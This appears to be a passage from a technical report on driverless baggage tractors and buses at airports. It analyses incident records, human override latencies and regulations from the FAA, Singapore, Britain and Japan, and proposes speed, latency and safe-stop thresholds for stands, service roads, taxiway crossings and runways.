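Better software doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the route also changed. During the trial, building work forced the tractor to take a detour round a pier, parts of which had a single lane. The service route runs along the terminal, serves three stands and has traffic signals that give the tractors priority. Other vehicles or equipment in the way caused all 47 interventions, and in one case an airport bus ran a red light. Japan Airlines' *空港グランドハンドリング業務の生産性向上に向けた取り組み事例（自動運転レベル4）* (2026) describes similar problems at Narita, where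 misplaced equipment, drivers who ignore the rules and roadside weeds can all stop a tractor, but it gives no counts.

The 47 interventions in six months average fewer than two a week, which nearby ramp staff could handle between other jobs. A fleet ten times as busy might need help two or three times a day. All Nippon Airways reports no malfunctions in the 1,791 runs, so the upper bound on the malfunction rate is 0.17% per run, the same as the bound for safety issues at Atlantic City. Neither bound covers crossing an aircraft's path, which the Haneda tractors don't yet do.

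### A correct stop and a wrong restart

On 19 August 2025, an empty driverless bus at Hong Kong airport came up behind a parked aircraft tow tractor whose rear stuck out into the lane. Mok's *Driverless shuttle bus hits tow tractor in second Hong Kong airport collision* reports that the bus detected the tractor and stopped instead of crossing into the opposite lane. It then sent an alert to the control centre, as the procedure required. A duty officer mistakenly told it to carry on, and it drove into the tractor. Nobody was hurt.

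Up to that moment, the bus had met all seven track-test conditions, including waiting for an authorised person to release it. The case weakens the argument for relying on a person's approval alone, because the bus's sensors had already detected the obstruction and the software still carried out an instruction to drive into it. A safer design would require both the officer's approval and a clear path. If either was missing, the bus would stay where it was until somebody had gone to look.

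An investigation of such a case should also establish what the officer could see and how long the decision took. A remote operator could achieve an excellent average response time by answering every alert within two seconds without looking at the camera image.

The same risk exists on public roads. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla filed four more crash reports with the US road safety regulator, one of which, involving a Model Y, is classified as a remote operator collision.

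Hong Kong's earlier collision, on 22 June 2025, involved two driverless staff buses at a T-junction. The Standard's *Airport to adjust autonomous bus algorithms after collision* reports the findings of the Airport Authority, which runs the airport. The bus on the main road paused for more than three seconds, so the software of the bus on the side road classified it as stationary and drove forward. Both buses braked, almost stopped within 0.3 seconds of each other, and touched at 2.2 km/h.

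The Airport Authority concluded that the braking systems had worked properly. This was true in a narrow sense, since a bus braking at 2.5 m/s² needs only another 7 centimetres to stop from 2.2 km/h. But the buses were hazards to each other, and a safe stop has failed if it ends in contact, however well the brakes perform. The authority's remedies were lower approach speeds, more braking time and better communication between vehicles, all of which take effect before the brakes are applied.

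RTHK's *Autonomous bus runs partially resume after collision* (2025) reports that some buses were running again the next day. An engineer interviewed by RTHK wanted controlled tests, updated training for remote operators and third-party certification. Chiu's *CE: Ensure safety of driverless vehicles* (2025) reports that the government had ordered the Airport Authority itself to investigate. An operator knows its own vehicles best, but it also has an interest in resuming service.

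Collisions between driverless vehicles and aircraft are harder to find, and the clearest example involves a private car. In 2022, a Tesla struck a private jet at an event in Washington state after the car's owner reportedly used Smart Summon, a feature that brings an empty car to its owner. According to The Mirror's *Tesla on autopilot slams into £2.7million private jet* (2022), the car then pushed the jet across the tarmac. If so, neither the car's sensors nor its owner stopped it even at first contact. This is only a press account, but it describes the same hazard as the pushback example.

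### Takeover times from road tests

Records from automated car tests on public roads include far more overrides than airport records do. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with mean takeover times that ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds by manufacturer. From the same data, Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds.

That overall mean depends mostly on the faster manufacturers. If all four had counted equally, it would have been at least 1.40 seconds, so the average must give more weight to companies with more takeovers. The manufacturer with the 3.10-second mean supplied at most about 14% of the cases.

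The manufacturers timed these takeovers themselves, and nothing ensured that they all measured the same interval. One company could count from the fault to the first braking, and another from the warning to the moment the driver's hands reach the wheel. The same takeover would then look much quicker in the second company's figures, so a company's longer times don't necessarily mean that its drivers were slow.

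Many takeovers happen without a warning, so there is no clear moment from which to measure latency. If a test driver brakes because she dislikes the way the car is approaching a cyclist, the need for an override arose at some point in the preceding seconds, and only a review of the video could show when. A company might leave such a case out, record a latency of zero or estimate it, and each choice changes the mean latency.

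The number of takeovers is an equally poor guide to safety. At Haneda, the monitors stopped the vehicles five times, and the companies considered every stop unnecessary. A company that tells its drivers to intervene at the first doubt will report more takeovers than one that tells them to wait, though its testing is probably safer. Drivers who know their company wants few takeovers may wait too long.

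Even a driver who reacts quickly can have too little time to prevent a crash. On 29 August 2025, an automated bus with a driver at the controls was carrying 12 passengers along a main road in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, when it swerved left at about 20 km/h. It hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h, and three people were slightly injured. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) attributes the swerve to a design flaw that allowed the software to read an old target position, which the bus then steered back towards. The collision-avoidance function did not activate.

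If the bus travelled five metres between the swerve and the tree, the driver had just over a second to react. Attentive drivers in the Phoenix experiment took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds only to respond to a sudden drift. The software flaw had existed since development, and investigators later reproduced it in simulation. The model had already received Level 4 approval elsewhere. A vehicle that can swerve like this needs hard limits on its steering near a parked aircraft, because a safety driver can't be relied on to correct the swerve in time.

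### Stops that caused harm

Stopping, or moving to a better place to stop, has injured people on public roads. In the most serious case, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi travelling at about 31 km/h. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. According to kvynlim's *AV Safety Incidents, Near-Misses, and Lessons Learned from Production Deployments*, which draws on an external investigation, the software misclassified the collision and began the manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The taxi pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

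If the vehicle averaged half its top speed, it would have covered those 6 metres in about 3.5 seconds. In the earlier estimate, an attentive remote operator needed 3.4 seconds to make a vehicle begin braking. Human supervision could hardly have prevented the injury, so the vehicle itself must be programmed to stay still after any actual or suspected contact until a person has checked around and underneath it. An airport tractor that can drive to a lay-by after losing its link should have that ability switched off once it has touched something.

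A needless stop can be dangerous too. On 25 May 2026, about an hour after its first trip with passengers, an automated bus in Gothenburg met an oncoming tour bus close to the centre line. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly to slow down. The system then braked hard, stopping the bus from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds, and a tram hit it from behind at about 22 km/h. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* reports these details, citing an internal investigation by Vy, the bus operator. No one was seriously injured.

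The bus slowed at an average of about 2.6 m/s², well within the 4 m/s² that UN Regulation 157 allows in a minimal risk manoeuvre. It would have covered about 11 metres while stopping. The tram was 12 metres behind at 28 km/h, so its driver had about 23 metres to stop. If the tram could slow at 2.5 m/s², he had to start braking within 1.4 seconds of the bus starting to brake.

Vy concluded that the tram was probably too close, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Like the tram driver, someone driving a baggage train behind a driverless tractor would have little reason to expect it to stop for an oncoming vehicle that was about to pass. An airport that introduces such tractors should therefore set a minimum following distance for other drivers.

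In other cases the vehicle stops correctly but can't get out of the way. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry reversed into an automated shuttle that had stopped for it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the collision to driver error and a lack of easy access to the shuttle's manual controller, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019). The shuttle had an attendant on board, but an override that takes half a minute to fetch is too slow when a lorry, or an aircraft on pushback, is a few metres away. The same applies to a tractor whose only manual controls are in a locked cabinet.

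### Events that never reach the record

Service records include problems that few test planners would think of. A tester might stage a blocked lane but would be less likely to include a duty officer who tells the bus to drive on. Measuring how often airport staff leave a fuel truck in the bus's path would take months of ordinary service.

The records are weakest on events that look harmless. An official Swiss list of events in automated driving trials includes one from February 2026, when another vehicle hit a test vehicle from behind in a traffic queue. According to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*, the list does not show whether the test vehicle was in automated mode, and the authorities released the list only after a freedom of information request. Without knowing the mode, nobody can tell whether to count the event as an automated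 stop.

Both of Hong Kong's collisions involved the airport's six staff buses, but their collision rate is unknown because the published distance of three million kilometres covers the whole fleet. If the buses drove a tenth of that distance, they had one collision per 150,000 kilometres. If they drove a hundredth, they had one per 15,000. Even with the right distance, the rate would be uncertain, because two collisions give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number.

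Near misses are harder still, but an airport can estimate how many it overlooks by counting them in two independent ways. Suppose remote operators log 40 near misses in a month, and reviewers who watch the fixed cameras without seeing that log find 30. If 24 appear in both lists, then

**estimated total = first count × second count / number in both**

which gives 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two lists contain 46 different events, so about four escaped everybody. The estimate will be too low if the same events are hard to spot in both ways. A tractor that passes half a metre under a wingtip at night, without slowing down, may leave no trace in either list.

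## Airport rules and the thresholds that make sense near aircraft

Neither the FAA nor Singapore's aviation authority, CAAS, has set a limit in seconds for override time or a required success rate for safe stops. Service records also contain too few latency measurements for an airport to copy a limit that has worked elsewhere. Each airport therefore has to derive its own thresholds from its clearances, vehicle speeds and the harm it is prepared to accept.

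### The FAA's "instantaneous control"

The FAA's May 2025 bulletin, *Testing and Demonstrating Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) at Federally Obligated Airports*, limits autonomous vehicles at American airports to testing and demonstration in non-movement areas and certain remote and landside areas. It bars them from active runways and taxiways and from the surrounding safety areas and object-free areas.

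When the vehicle is near moving aircraft, or near workers and vehicles that aren't part of the test, a trained human monitor should be in or near it and able to take control at any time. The bulletin's checklist calls for a stop mechanism that the monitor can activate, with an optional second one at the control station. It also calls for a lost-link and recovery procedure.

A footnote in the FAA bulletin counts the daily use of an automated baggage tractor as "testing" if a human operator can regain "instantaneous control" when the automation fails. Whether an airport can use the tractor in regular service may therefore depend on the meaning of "instantaneous control", which the FAA doesn't define.

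Nobody could comply with these rules literally, because even attentive drivers need time to react. In the Phoenix experiment, attentive drivers took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to respond to a lurch they could feel. The predicted mean response time for a driver monitoring the road is 1.62 seconds, during which a tractor at 15 km/h travels 6.8 metres.

The phrase could mean that the person must be able to stop the vehicle before it reaches anything, or only that the vehicle must obey at once, without a login or a request for confirmation. The first reading is more useful because it includes the person's reaction. The permitted latency then depends on speed and distance, and an airport can calculate it for each place.

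"Near" is also undefined. A person monitoring from a following vehicle with a remote stop, as at Haneda, would seem to qualify, but someone who has to run ten metres to the stop button should not, because the run alone takes about three seconds.

The bulletin is more permissive than the FAA's earlier position. The FAA's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems (AGVS) Technology on Airports* (2024) stated that the agency had not authorised airside use, although it supported tests in controlled environments. It grouped aprons with runways and taxiways as places with significantly different hazards. The bulletin, issued fifteen months later, counts aprons among the controlled environments.

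The bulletin still appears to be the FAA's current guidance, though more is coming. The agency's list of airport publications for 2026, *Airport News & Information* (2026), contains nothing new on these vehicles up to 4 December. The FAA has asked industry for information on the design and testing of such vehicles, including emergency shutoffs and lost links, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry input on autonomous ground vehicle systems for airports* (2025). Gorman's *Autonomous Ground Vehicle Systems Research Presentation* (2026) lists human factors and complex operational testing among the agency's planned research, and describes visits to early adopters that will support guidance for both movement and non-movement areas. The FAA's *State-of-Technology Review* (August 2026) finds the movement area harder because of high-speed aircraft and strict oversight.

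### Singapore's test phases

CAAS describes testing in much more detail. Its July 2025 circular sets out five phases for a vehicle without a safe record elsewhere. The distances below combine day and night driving.

| Phase | Setting | Distance | Main pass criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Closed area | 1,000 km | Meets each requirement at least three times |
| 1 | Live routes, no load | 2,500 km | No contribution to an incident, no intervention to prevent one, no departure from the route |
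| 2 | Live routes, with load or passengers | 27,500 km | Same as phase 1 |
| 3 | Live routes, no load, remote operator added | 5,000 km | Meets each requirement at least three times; remote centre can monitor and control the vehicle |
| 4 | Live routes, with load or passengers, remote operator | 5,000 km | Criteria of phases 1 and 3 together, for the whole phase |

Someone stays on board throughout the five phases, which total 41,000 kilometres. CAAS also accepts moving hours in place of distance, at about 20 km/h, so the whole programme takes roughly 2,050 hours of driving.

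Vehicles with a safe record at other airports follow a shorter programme. It has two phases in a controlled environment and two in live traffic, which last at least 12 and 8 continuous weeks. The live phases may include stands and airside roads but not manoeuvring areas.

Phase 3 is the most relevant to overrides. Testers disable the remote-control centre, the sensors and the cameras in turn, leave the vehicle stuck behind an obstacle, and send it unsafe commands.

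The same safety drivers and remote operators must stay for the whole test, unless equally trained people replace them. This makes the phases easier to compare, but the results come from one team, which may be quicker than the people an airport hires later. In the shorter programme, CAAS sets no limit on how many vehicles one remote operator may supervise, provided the operator can demonstrate that the arrangement works.

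The circular requires every vehicle to carry a recorder that logs each override and its type, every remote command, braking, and network delay and bandwidth. An airport can use these records to calculate the delay between a command and the first braking. Someone has to review the video to find when the hazard appeared, and the operator must keep that video for at least 30 days. The required outside cameras face forwards and backwards, so they could miss an aircraft's tail coming from the side. Adding side cameras and reviewing the video of every override within the 30 days would let the airport measure each override's full latency, starting from when the hazard appeared.

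### Commands a vehicle may refuse

CAAS requires that, at any time, the safety driver can override the vehicle and the remote operator can switch off its autonomous mode. But according to a footnote, the vehicle should carry out a remote command, such as "stop", only if it assesses the command as safe. If an operator sees an aircraft's tail that the sensors have missed and sends a stop command, the vehicle could assess stopping as unnecessary or unsafe and drive on.

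It makes sense to let the software veto commands to drive but never an emergency stop. A veto would have helped when the Hong Kong bus followed an officer's mistaken instruction to continue. Wrongly vetoing a command to drive leaves the vehicle where it is, but the vehicle would keep going towards the hazard if the software wrongly vetoed a stop.

A stop command is difficult to handle when the vehicle is crossing a taxiway, where halting may be worse than continuing. Two separate controls would solve most of this problem. An ordinary remote stop could bring the vehicle to the next acceptable stopping place, while an emergency stop would always brake immediately. The operator would need training in when to use each, and the two controls would have to be hard to confuse at the operator's desk.

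### Interventions that count against the vehicle

A vehicle fails phases 1, 2 and 4 if a person has to intervene to prevent an incident. This rule is reasonable, because a vehicle that needs that intervention isn't ready. But the person deciding whether to intervene may also know that pressing the brake could cancel months of work.

A vehicle that needs an intervention once every 10,000 km on average has only a 6% chance of completing the 27,500 km of phase 2 without one. If the safety driver doesn't intervene in half of those cases and nothing goes wrong, the chance of passing rises to 25%. The criterion therefore gives safety drivers a reason to hesitate, but whether those at airports do so for this reason has not yet been measured.

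An airport could keep the criterion and remove most of the incentive by having someone independent of the developer replay the sensor data from each intervention without the driver's input. The vehicle would fail only if the replay ended in an incident, so the driver would never face a penalty for stopping too early.

### Rules in Britain and Japan

In Britain, an aerodrome needs approval from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) before operating driverless vehicles, under the CAA's *Requirement for an Airside Driving Permit (ADP) Scheme* (2026). Because the CAA oversees the safety of aircraft and the Health and Safety Executive oversees the safety of people at work, a tractor that could hit an aircraft engine or a worker concerns both regulators.

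Japan's rules are more specific about what happens after a vehicle stops. The transport ministry's *運用ルールＷＧ（ガイダンス等改正検討）* (2024) describes revisions due to apply from January 2025. If the link fails, the vehicle must stop by itself in a safe place. The operator must have responders on duty who go to a stranded vehicle and move it if it has stopped where parking is forbidden. A remote monitor must watch the vehicle constantly when it is on a lane that aircraft cross during pushback.

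These duties have no specified time limits. The ministry's *遠隔監視要件チェックリスト* (2024), a checklist for remote monitoring, treats a marked delay or a loss of sharpness in the picture as a failed transmission. Its earlier draft requirements, *自動運転レベル４相当の要件（案）の見直しについて* (2022), would require vehicles to start and stop "without delay". A tester can't pass or fail a system on that wording, because a half-second delay may be harmless on an empty road but far too long next to an aircraft's wing.

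### How much time a clearance leaves

The stopping formula gives the longest latency allowed for a given clear distance. The table uses 4.5 and 7.5 metres as example gaps between a tractor and a parked aircraft, and the 25 metres from the earlier pushback example. The tractor alone brakes at 2 m/s² and the full baggage train at 0.77 m/s². An airport should substitute the clearances and speed limits from its own stand plans and driving rules.

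| Speed | Clear distance | Latency limit, tractor alone | Latency limit, full train | Safety driver in time | Remote operator in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | 4.5 m | 0.04 s | Cannot stop | Never | Never |
| 15 km/h | 7.5 m | 0.76 s | Cannot stop | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 15 km/h | 25 m | 4.96 s | 3.29 s | 99% | 87% |
| 10 km/h | 4.5 m | 0.93 s | Cannot stop | Under 1% | Under 1% |
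| 10 km/h | 7.5 m | 2.01 s | 0.90 s | 54% | 13% |
| 6 km/h | 4.5 m | 2.28 s | 1.62 s | 67% | 22% |
| 6 km/h | 7.5 m | 4.08 s | 3.42 s | 97% | 75% |

The last two columns are rough estimates for the tractor alone. They use the skewed distribution described earlier, with mean response times of 1.62 seconds for a safety driver who is monitoring and 2.9 seconds for a remote operator who is watching, plus half a second for the machine. They leave out people who never respond, so the true figures are probably lower.

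At 15 km/h, a safety driver with 7.5 metres to stop has less time to react than most people need, and one with 4.5 metres has effectively none. Slowing to 6 km/h helps much more than training people to react faster could. Even at 6 km/h, a safety driver with 4.5 metres would be too late about one time in three.

A human override should count as protection only if it works nearly every time it is needed. If the slowest 1% of responses still have to be fast enough, the total latency to plan for is about 4.9 seconds for the safety driver and 8.4 seconds for the remote operator. With 4.5 metres of clearance, the tractor alone could travel at no more than 3.2 km/h with a safety driver and 1.9 km/h with a remote operator.

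Automatic braking makes practical speeds possible. If one second passes between the hazard appearing and the brakes taking hold, the tractor alone can stop within 4.5 metres from up to 9.7 km/h, and the full train from up to 7.1 km/h. Automatic braking works only for hazards the sensors can detect.

### At the stand

Near a parked aircraft, the danger comes from a vehicle that steers wrongly or fails to slow down. Response time starts when the vehicle leaves its intended path, and a person watching may need a moment to notice.

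A limit of 6 km/h seems right here. With one second of automatic latency, the full train stops in about 3.5 metres, which leaves about a metre in a 4.5-metre gap. If the brakes never come on, the collision has 16% of the energy it would have at 15 km/h. Low speed is the only one of these protections that still helps when the sensors miss an engine cowling and the person is looking away.

Loading brings the train closer than 4.5 metres. With one metre left, the same calculation gives a limit of 2.5 km/h for the full train. An airport that doesn't trust the vehicle at that distance can have a person drive the last part, provided the handover happens while the train is stopped.

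The override remains useful as a backup at the stand. Pressing a stop button should start braking within half a second, and loaders should be able to reach a button from either side of the tractor.

### On service roads

A road that aircraft don't cross poses an ordinary traffic problem. The lane behind parked aircraft is harder because a pushback can begin at any time.

At 15 km/h and 25 metres from the aircraft's path, a safety driver in a tractor without trailers would almost always stop in time. With the full train, a safety driver would stop in time in an estimated 92% of cases, and a remote operator in only 57%. On these figures, Japan's requirement for constant remote monitoring is sensible but not enough by itself for a heavy train. To stop in time even with the slowest 1% of responses, the train would have to slow to about 12.5 km/h with a safety driver, or just under 9 km/h with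 a remote operator who is watching nothing else.

Stopping the traffic before the aircraft moves would be better. The Japanese ministry has considered having ground staff put out cones, but it worries that this would add to their work and that they may leave the lane unattended. In the longer term, it wants the airport's traffic-management system to halt automated vehicles while aircraft enter or leave a stand.

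Such a system should give each tractor permission to pass a holding line, and the permission should expire within seconds, so a tractor that loses its link before reaching the line stays behind it. Before starting the pushback, the tug driver would also need confirmation that every tractor is either behind the line or clear of the aircraft's path. The person's reaction time then no longer matters, though someone should still be able to stop both the tractor and the tug.

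### On taxiway crossings

A tractor that stops on a crossing becomes an obstacle, so it should either stop before the line or keep moving until its last dolly is clear.

A 15-metre train needs 8.4 seconds to clear a 20-metre crossing at 15 km/h. Suppose the train breaks down just before it gets clear, while an aircraft is taxiing towards the crossing at 10 metres per second.

| Step | Time | Distance the aircraft travels |
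|---|---|---|
| Train crosses, then breaks down | 8.4 s | 84 m |
| Alarm reaches the remote operator | 5 s | 50 m |
| Operator calls the tower | 10 s | 100 m |
| Controller tells the pilot to stop | 10 s | 100 m |
| Pilot reacts | 2 s | 20 m |
| Aircraft brakes at 1.5 m/s² | 6.7 s | 33 m |

The total is about 390 metres. The radio call times are assumed, and an airport should measure them in a drill. With these values, a tractor shouldn't enter the crossing unless the nearest approaching aircraft is at least 390 metres away or a controller is holding it. An alarm that goes straight to the tower would save ten seconds and reduce the distance to about 290 metres. A pilot may well see the train sooner, but not necessarily at night or in rain.

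Once the tractor is on the crossing, an override that can only stop it is no protection, because someone who sees an aircraft approaching may need to drive the tractor clear. A safety driver can do that, and so can a remote operator with full driving controls and a working link, but a remote operator with only a stop button can't.

### On runways

No threshold for override time makes sense on an active runway. If the holding line is 90 metres from the centreline, a tractor at 25 km/h takes 13 seconds to drive from the centreline to the line, and in that time an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second covers about 900 metres. If the tractor breaks down on the runway, better brakes would not help, and the only remedy is to keep the aircraft from landing.

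The National Academies report *Advanced Ground Vehicle Technologies for Airside Operations* gives an example of a suitable fail-safe state, in which a vehicle with a fatal failure moves off the runway, or reports its position if it can't. That is the right aim, but a vehicle whose drive motor has failed can't leave the runway on its own. Removing it would require a backup drive system or a recovery vehicle already in position, and the airport would still need to keep aircraft off the runway until it was clear.

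Closing the runway is more practical. To reduce risk, the National Academies suggest, for example, running a group of snowploughs behind a human-driven leader only between midnight and 3 a.m., when no commercial flights are scheduled. On a closed runway, the vehicles can follow the limits for service roads, provided a person confirms that they have all left before the runway reopens.

### Warning people and moving the vehicle

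A tractor that stops in a lane behind a parked aircraft may be in the path of its jet blast, which can shift light containers and knock people over. The pushback crew and the pilot need to know about the stopped tractor because they can delay applying power. MLIT's *自動運転L4相当の導入に向けた今後の課題と対応策（運用ルール）* (2024), an earlier Japanese ministry paper, acknowledges that vehicles have difficulty detecting blast. The interim measure is to install shared cameras and have a supervisor start and stop the tractors remotely.

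Fire-service routes leave even less time. Suppose fire engines have three minutes to reach an aircraft and normally take two and a half. A tractor blocking the route then has 30 seconds to move, and a member of staff 100 metres away would need more than a minute to walk to it. CAAS expects vehicles to pull over for emergency traffic, and Japan requires operators to mark the places where a vehicle can't pull aside. Automated vehicles should stay off those stretches unless a fire engine can pass a stopped train.

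For other places, the time allowed for removal can follow from how often aircraft pass. If aircraft arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, and removing the vehicle takes *T*, the chance of obstructing at least one is

**P = 1 − e^(−λT)**

On a taxiway with 20 aircraft an hour, a stopped vehicle that takes five minutes to remove would obstruct at least one aircraft 81% of the time. If removal takes one minute, that falls to 28%. In a lane with a pushback every 15 minutes, a five-minute removal also has a 28% chance of obstructing an aircraft. A reasonable limit on removal time is therefore a third of the average interval between aircraft. One minute is too short for call-out staff to remove a vehicle, so a taxiway crossing needs someone on board, an escort vehicle or remote driving.

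In its checklist, the FAA asks for procedures to notify airport operations immediately of a malfunction, a lost link or a departure from the planned course, and to notify the tower and fire service immediately of an emergency such as a vehicle entering the movement area. Based on the steps above, a fair limit for "immediately" is five seconds for an automatic alarm and 15 seconds for one that a person passes on.

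Location transmitters would help controllers find the vehicle. AAAE's *FAA Announces $16.5M Investment to Equip Its Airport Ground Vehicles with Transponders* (2026) reports that the FAA will fit them to about 1,900 of its own vehicles. A transmitter shows where a tractor is, but not whether it has broken down or is waiting its turn, so the alarm has to be separate.

### How often a safe stop has to work

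The required success rate depends on how many demands occur near aircraft, how often a failed stop leads to harm, and how much harm the airport will accept:

**required success rate = 1 − H / (N × c)**

where

- *H* is the tolerable number of harmful events per year
- *N* is the number of demands near aircraft per year
- *c* is the chance that a failed stop causes harm

A fleet of 20 tractors that each make 20 trips a day would make 146,000 trips a year. NCMS's *Latest Airfield Autonomy Initiative Achieves 99.55% Success Rate* reports eight unsuccessful missions out of 1,763. That rate can serve as a placeholder for the frequency of demands, though a weak one because none of those vehicles towed baggage. It would give the fleet about 660 demands a year.

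Suppose a tenth of them (66) occur near an aircraft, and one in ten failed stops there would end in contact. If the airport accepts one aircraft strike in 20 years, *H* is 0.05 and the required success rate is about 99.2%. Testers would need 396 independent trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Required success rate | Trials without a failure |
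|---|---|---|
| None | 99.25% | 396 |
| Half of the demands occur near aircraft | 99.85% | 1,984 |
| Every failed stop near an aircraft causes harm | 99.92% | 3,968 |
| A safety driver catches two-thirds of failed stops | 97.7% | 131 |

The two-thirds credit for the human override in the last row comes from the estimate for 6 km/h and 4.5 metres, and it assumes that the driver is alert and fails independently of the vehicle. An airport should apply this credit only after measuring the override in unannounced tests, and never for a remote operator who relies on the same link that has just failed.

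One strike in 20 years is also only an example. The airport could instead count how often its human drivers hit aircraft and require the automated fleet to have fewer strikes over the same number of trips. That is easier to defend to airlines, but strikes are so rare that the comparison will be imprecise.

For stops at a taxiway holding line, a 99.9% success rate is a better target because any failure puts a vehicle in front of aircraft. Showing that the tractors meet it would take 2,995 trials without a failure, but many of these can come from ordinary service. If the tractors have to stop at the line 25 times a day, an airport can record 2,995 stops in four months with safety drivers on board. Staged faults still need separate trials.

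### Proposed thresholds

The thresholds below come from the examples in this section, and no regulator has adopted them. They apply to the full baggage train unless marked otherwise in the table. "Automatic latency" is the time from when the hazard appears until the brakes take hold. Wet surfaces, slopes and smaller clearances require lower speeds.

| Place | Speed and latency | What a human override counts as | Safe-stop success | After an unplanned stop |
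|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand, 4.5 m clearance | 6 km/h, or 2.5 km/h with 1 m left; automatic latency 1 s; button to braking 0.5 s | Backup only | 99.2% | Warn stand crew within 15 s; clear within 5 min |
| Service road crossed by pushbacks, with holding signals | 15 km/h; automatic latency 1 s | Backup only | 99.9% at the holding line | Warn pushback crew within 15 s; clear within 5 min |
| Same road without signals, 25 m of clear view | 12 km/h with a safety driver (latency 4.9 s); 8 km/h with a remote operator watching one vehicle (8.4 s) | Protection, if unannounced tests confirm these latencies | 99.2% | Same as above |
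| Taxiway crossing | 15 km/h; enter only if aircraft are held or at least 390 m away (290 m with a direct alarm) | Protection only if the person can drive the vehicle clear | 99.9% at the holding line | Alarm to the tower within 5 s, or 15 s through an operator; clear within 1 min |
| Fire-service route | No route where a stopped train would block a fire engine | Not protection | No rate makes blocking acceptable | Warn the fire service within 5 s; clear within 30 s |
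| Active runway | No autonomous vehicles | Not protection | Not applicable | Alarm to the tower within 5 s if one enters by mistake |
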